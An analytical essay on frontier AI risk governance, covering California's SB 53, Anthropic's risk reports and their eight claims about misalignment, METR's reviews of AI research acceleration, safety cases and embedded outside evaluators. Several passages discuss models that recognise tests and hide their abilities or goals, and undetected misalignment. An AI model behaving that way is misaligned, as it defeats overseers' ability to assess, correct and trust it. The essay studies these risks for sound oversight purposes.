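The threshold of 50 casualties is about 16 million times lower than the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's questions about AI catastrophe, so a probability for one is useless for the other. The definition also seems to exclude ransomware attacks in which criminals use AI but direct it closely themselves, which would rule out most of what the nine cyber models measure. Because the harm has to come from one incident, the definition also excludes the accumulating harms that Kasirzadeh describes.

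SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds, assess risks and decide whether their safeguards are enough, but it sets no maximum probability of harm. Developers must also report on each new frontier model when they release it, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. A developer that breaks its own rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but one that follows lax rules is much less likely to be penalized.

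*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the lawmakers' reasoning. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could entrench bad policy, but waiting could leave people exposed. The lawmakers therefore trusted companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gave government bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

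A year after SB 53 passed, California was relying on companies' reports more than it was verifying them. The Carnegie report still leaves some basic choices to the state, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It also recommends that California improve its ability to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The quality of the companies' documents matters because they are meant to supply evidence for later laws.

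### How Anthropic argued that its risk was low

Anthropic published a practice report in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend) contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published full reports in 2026 and committed to publishing one every three to six months.

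Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses three threats: misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The report covers the period to 15 July and raises the risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blogger Mowshowitz notes in a commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, that cyberattacks are not among the core threats.

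The argument about misalignment has eight numbered claims. Some concern misalignment that Anthropic knows about, and others concern misalignment it may have missed, which could be pervasive (present in nearly everything the model does) or limited to certain contexts.

| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
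| 3 | Models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe misalignment that nobody has found and that depends on context | Low |
| 5 | Something prevents catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Likely |
| 6 | Something prevents catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claim 3 | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | The list of threats is sufficient | Yes |
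| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody created deliberately | Low |

Anthropic supports claim 3 with four smaller claims, each weaker than claim 3 itself. It judges hidden pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and on its tests of these models' alignment. It judges it "somewhat unlikely" based on experience with deliberately adversarial training and on the way it trained these models.

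Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts from even odds, and that each "unlikely" by itself would bring the probability down to 20% and each "somewhat unlikely" to 35%. In odds, these are 0.25 and 0.54. Multiplying all four gives

0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25 ≈ 0.018

or a probability of a little under 2%, which most people would call very unlikely. But if the four reasons all depended on the same thing, the probability would stay at about 20%.

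Anthropic lists four limitations: models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their capabilities and inclinations may change suddenly with scale, they may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The third could weaken several claims at once. A model that recognised tests could hide its abilities, which would undermine claim 1, and its goals, which would undermine the alignment tests behind claim 3. If earlier models did the same, the company's reassuring experience with them would also be weaker evidence.

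Combining the claims into an overall judgement is also difficult. Claims 3 and 6 form a chain, because hidden pervasive misalignment has to exist and then nothing must stop the harm. But the definition of "very unlikely" varies between official scales. The UN's climate panel uses it for a probability of 0% to 10%, and US intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%. If "somewhat likely" to be prevented means 60%, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.4% (0.01 × 0.4) when "very unlikely" means 1%, and 6% when it means 15%. Neither figure accounts for whether such a model would ever attempt anything catastrophic. Several of the other claims are about expected harm, which already combines likelihood with severity, so they cannot be multiplied into the same chain.

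Describing the risk in words has an advantage here, because the evidence could not support a figure like 0.4%, and critics can at least identify which claim in a numbered written argument is too confident. The change from "very low" to "low" is harder to interpret, since readers learn that the risk has risen but not by how much, or how much further it could rise before Anthropic would find it unacceptable.

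Claim 7 is about whether the list of hazards is complete, which is an old problem. Anthropic gives it about two pages, compared with twelve for claim 3. Claude, the company's AI model, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review. The review may catch mistakes, but it is poor evidence on whether models like Claude are hiding something.

Readers cannot fully check the report. It covers an unreleased system called Model 2, which outsiders have had no chance to test, and the public version omits some text. In an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic explained that it redacts passages that would make misuse easier or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Technical employees and some outside reviewers can read the redacted passages. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of these reports, came to think that they contain a lot of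 information, some of it alarming, that the company did not have to disclose. This counts in Anthropic's favour, provided, as Mowshowitz says, that the company is not silently leaving out the worst information.

### A disputed factor of two

The section on automated research had an outside check. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met only if the company observes or expects its AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

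The public version of the August report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because models were beginning to max out the tests. The evaluator METR had already judged, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that the evidence in the February edition did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was "very low".

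METR then reviewed the August section with access to the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was literally consistent with the estimate, but it understated the acceleration by leaving out how close the estimate was to two.

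METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the report's main conclusion that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July was low. It disagreed about the warning threshold, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

For October, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times. Its main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

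A threshold of exactly two is hard to apply to an estimate with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the interval describes the uncertainty in the true rate, there is roughly a 40% chance that the rate is two or more. The choice of decision rule then matters more than another decimal place in the estimate. A company that waits until its best estimate passes two would conclude that it has not crossed the threshold, while one that assumes it has crossed unless it is 90% sure otherwise would conclude that it has.

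Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her calculation also suggests that a threshold on the overall rate gives a late warning, because a company could be well into automating its research before its overall rate of progress came close to doubling. Progress comes partly from computing power and partly from better methods. If AI affects only the methods, these have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so the labour has to speed up four to nine times. If computing power and methods each provide half of normal progress, AI that tripled researchers' labour would improve methods 1.7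 times as fast and raise the overall rate by only about 37%.

Anthropic's position changed within days. In an amended stock market filing in early November, the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it said that it had met it (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It said it based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

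Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one describes a single model and the other describes where the company's research is heading. Including expectations in the threshold is sensible, because a warning is more useful before the event. But an expectation is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and a less cautious company could use the same wording to delay the announcement.

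OpenAI's April 2025 framework gives two signs that AI self-improvement has reached the Critical level. One is an AI agent that does research at a superhuman level. The other is AI producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for several months. A twofold acceleration would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold one. OpenAI's lower threshold, High, requires only the equivalent of giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. None of these thresholds comes with an estimate of how much more likely a catastrophe would be above it.

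Anthropic and OpenAI also organise the decision differently. Anthropic periodically produces a risk report covering all its relevant models. Under OpenAI's framework, staff prepare one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and an internal advisory group uses them to make a recommendation to the company's leaders. OpenAI's process ties the assessment closely to a release, while Anthropic's is better suited to risks from models that a company uses but never releases.

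### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear operators must submit one that sets out the hazards and shows they have reduced the risks as far as is reasonable. The regulator reviews it, and operators must update it regularly, especially when they change the plant significantly.

A safety case starts with a specific claim, for example that a model will not cause more than a certain amount of harm over the next year if the developer releases it in a certain way. It then sets out smaller claims that together would make the main claim true, and gives evidence for each. Anthropic's eight claims have much the same form, but no regulator has to accept them before the company can go on using its models.

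*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* argues that safety cases and capability tests are not enough without a full causal account of how hazards lead to harm. A risk model can provide this account and show how strong the evidence for each claim has to be. Suppose a developer expects ten serious attempts a year to misuse its AI model. The safeguards fail 10% of the time, and when they fail, the AI model's help makes 5% of attempts succeed. The expected number of successes is 10 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.05 a year. If the acceptable limit is 0.01 a year, the developer has to show that the safeguards fail no more than 2% of the time.

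The developer can then work out how much testing is enough. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 2%, it needs 149 independent attacks in a row to fail, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 5%. Fifty attempts with no successes are consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%, though without the risk model that result might seem convincing. Even 149 failed attacks would show little about what a skilled attacker could do if the testers' attacks were clumsy.

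The 2% is accurate only if the other inputs are. If there were 50 attempts a year instead of ten, the safeguards could fail at most 0.4% of the time, and the developer would need about 750 tests. A safety case that relies on a risk model therefore has all the model's weaknesses, including the omission of any route to harm. The developer would need separate evidence that the list of routes was adequate, which is the subject of Anthropic's claim 7.

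Safety cases can also go wrong because the people writing them want approval. In 2006, a British military aircraft called a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, largely because those preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe and treated the case as paperwork to confirm that. One precaution is to give a second team the same evidence and have it write the strongest case that the system is dangerous.

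### What outside assessors would need to see

METR had much of that access in its acceleration study. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received: metrics from each stage of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance to.

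According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the public did not see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR's other recent assessments had different terms.

| Assessment in 2026 | What METR worked from | What the companies held back |
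|---|---|---|
| Pilot on AI agents inside companies, February to March | Participation by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Nothing further that was important to the conclusions, except where noted |
| Misalignment section of the August report, October | Anthropic's internal version of the report alone | Nothing, though Anthropic could have vetoed publication |
| Acceleration of AI research, November | The private report, internal data and interviews | Most of the best evidence |

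The first row comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The second comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who call it relatively lightweight. That review drew only on Anthropic's written argument, so Anthropic had little reason to redact it. The assessment that examined the company's data most deeply also required the most trust from its readers. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

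Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. If that is right, publishing everything could increase the risk that the assessment was meant to measure. A regulator could read the full text in confidence, as an aviation authority reads a manufacturer's data. Mowshowitz would have Congress subpoena it. METR's compromise was a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so that readers at least knew where the gaps were.

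In September 2026, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposed giving independent evaluators more permanent, employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Most outside evaluators have tested models through external interfaces before release. This lets them learn how a model responds to requests, but not whether anyone reads the alarms, what internal agents have permission to change, or how long it takes to get approval to stop an agent. Working inside the company also allows stricter security than sending sensitive files out. Chief executives of frontier companies have committed to hosting such assessments.

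GovAI recommends starting with three areas: how the developer monitors its internal AI agents, what security controls and permissions apply to them, and whether the models are aligned. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. It also lists seven matters to settle in advance: scope, how evaluators gather information, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. Disclosure and escalation look the hardest. Evaluators who can see everything but need the company's permission to publish are in much the same position METR was in in November. If they find a serious problem, they also need to report it to someone with the power to stop the work, and it is often unclear from the companies' public documents who that is.

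Keeping evaluators independent will take some effort, because few people have the necessary expertise and they move between employers. By the time the Carnegie report came out, one of its writers had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. Evaluators who spend months inside a company may also come to share its staff's views. Rotating evaluators, and paying them from a common fund instead of having the company under assessment pay them, would help with both problems.

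Even quarterly reports may be too slow. Anthropic's August report covered models up to 15 July, and METR's review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after that cutoff. If the company's models were improving twice as fast as before, those 16 weeks brought about as much progress as 32 weeks had previously. An evaluator already inside the company could have questioned the words "not yet by a factor of 2" before Anthropic published them.
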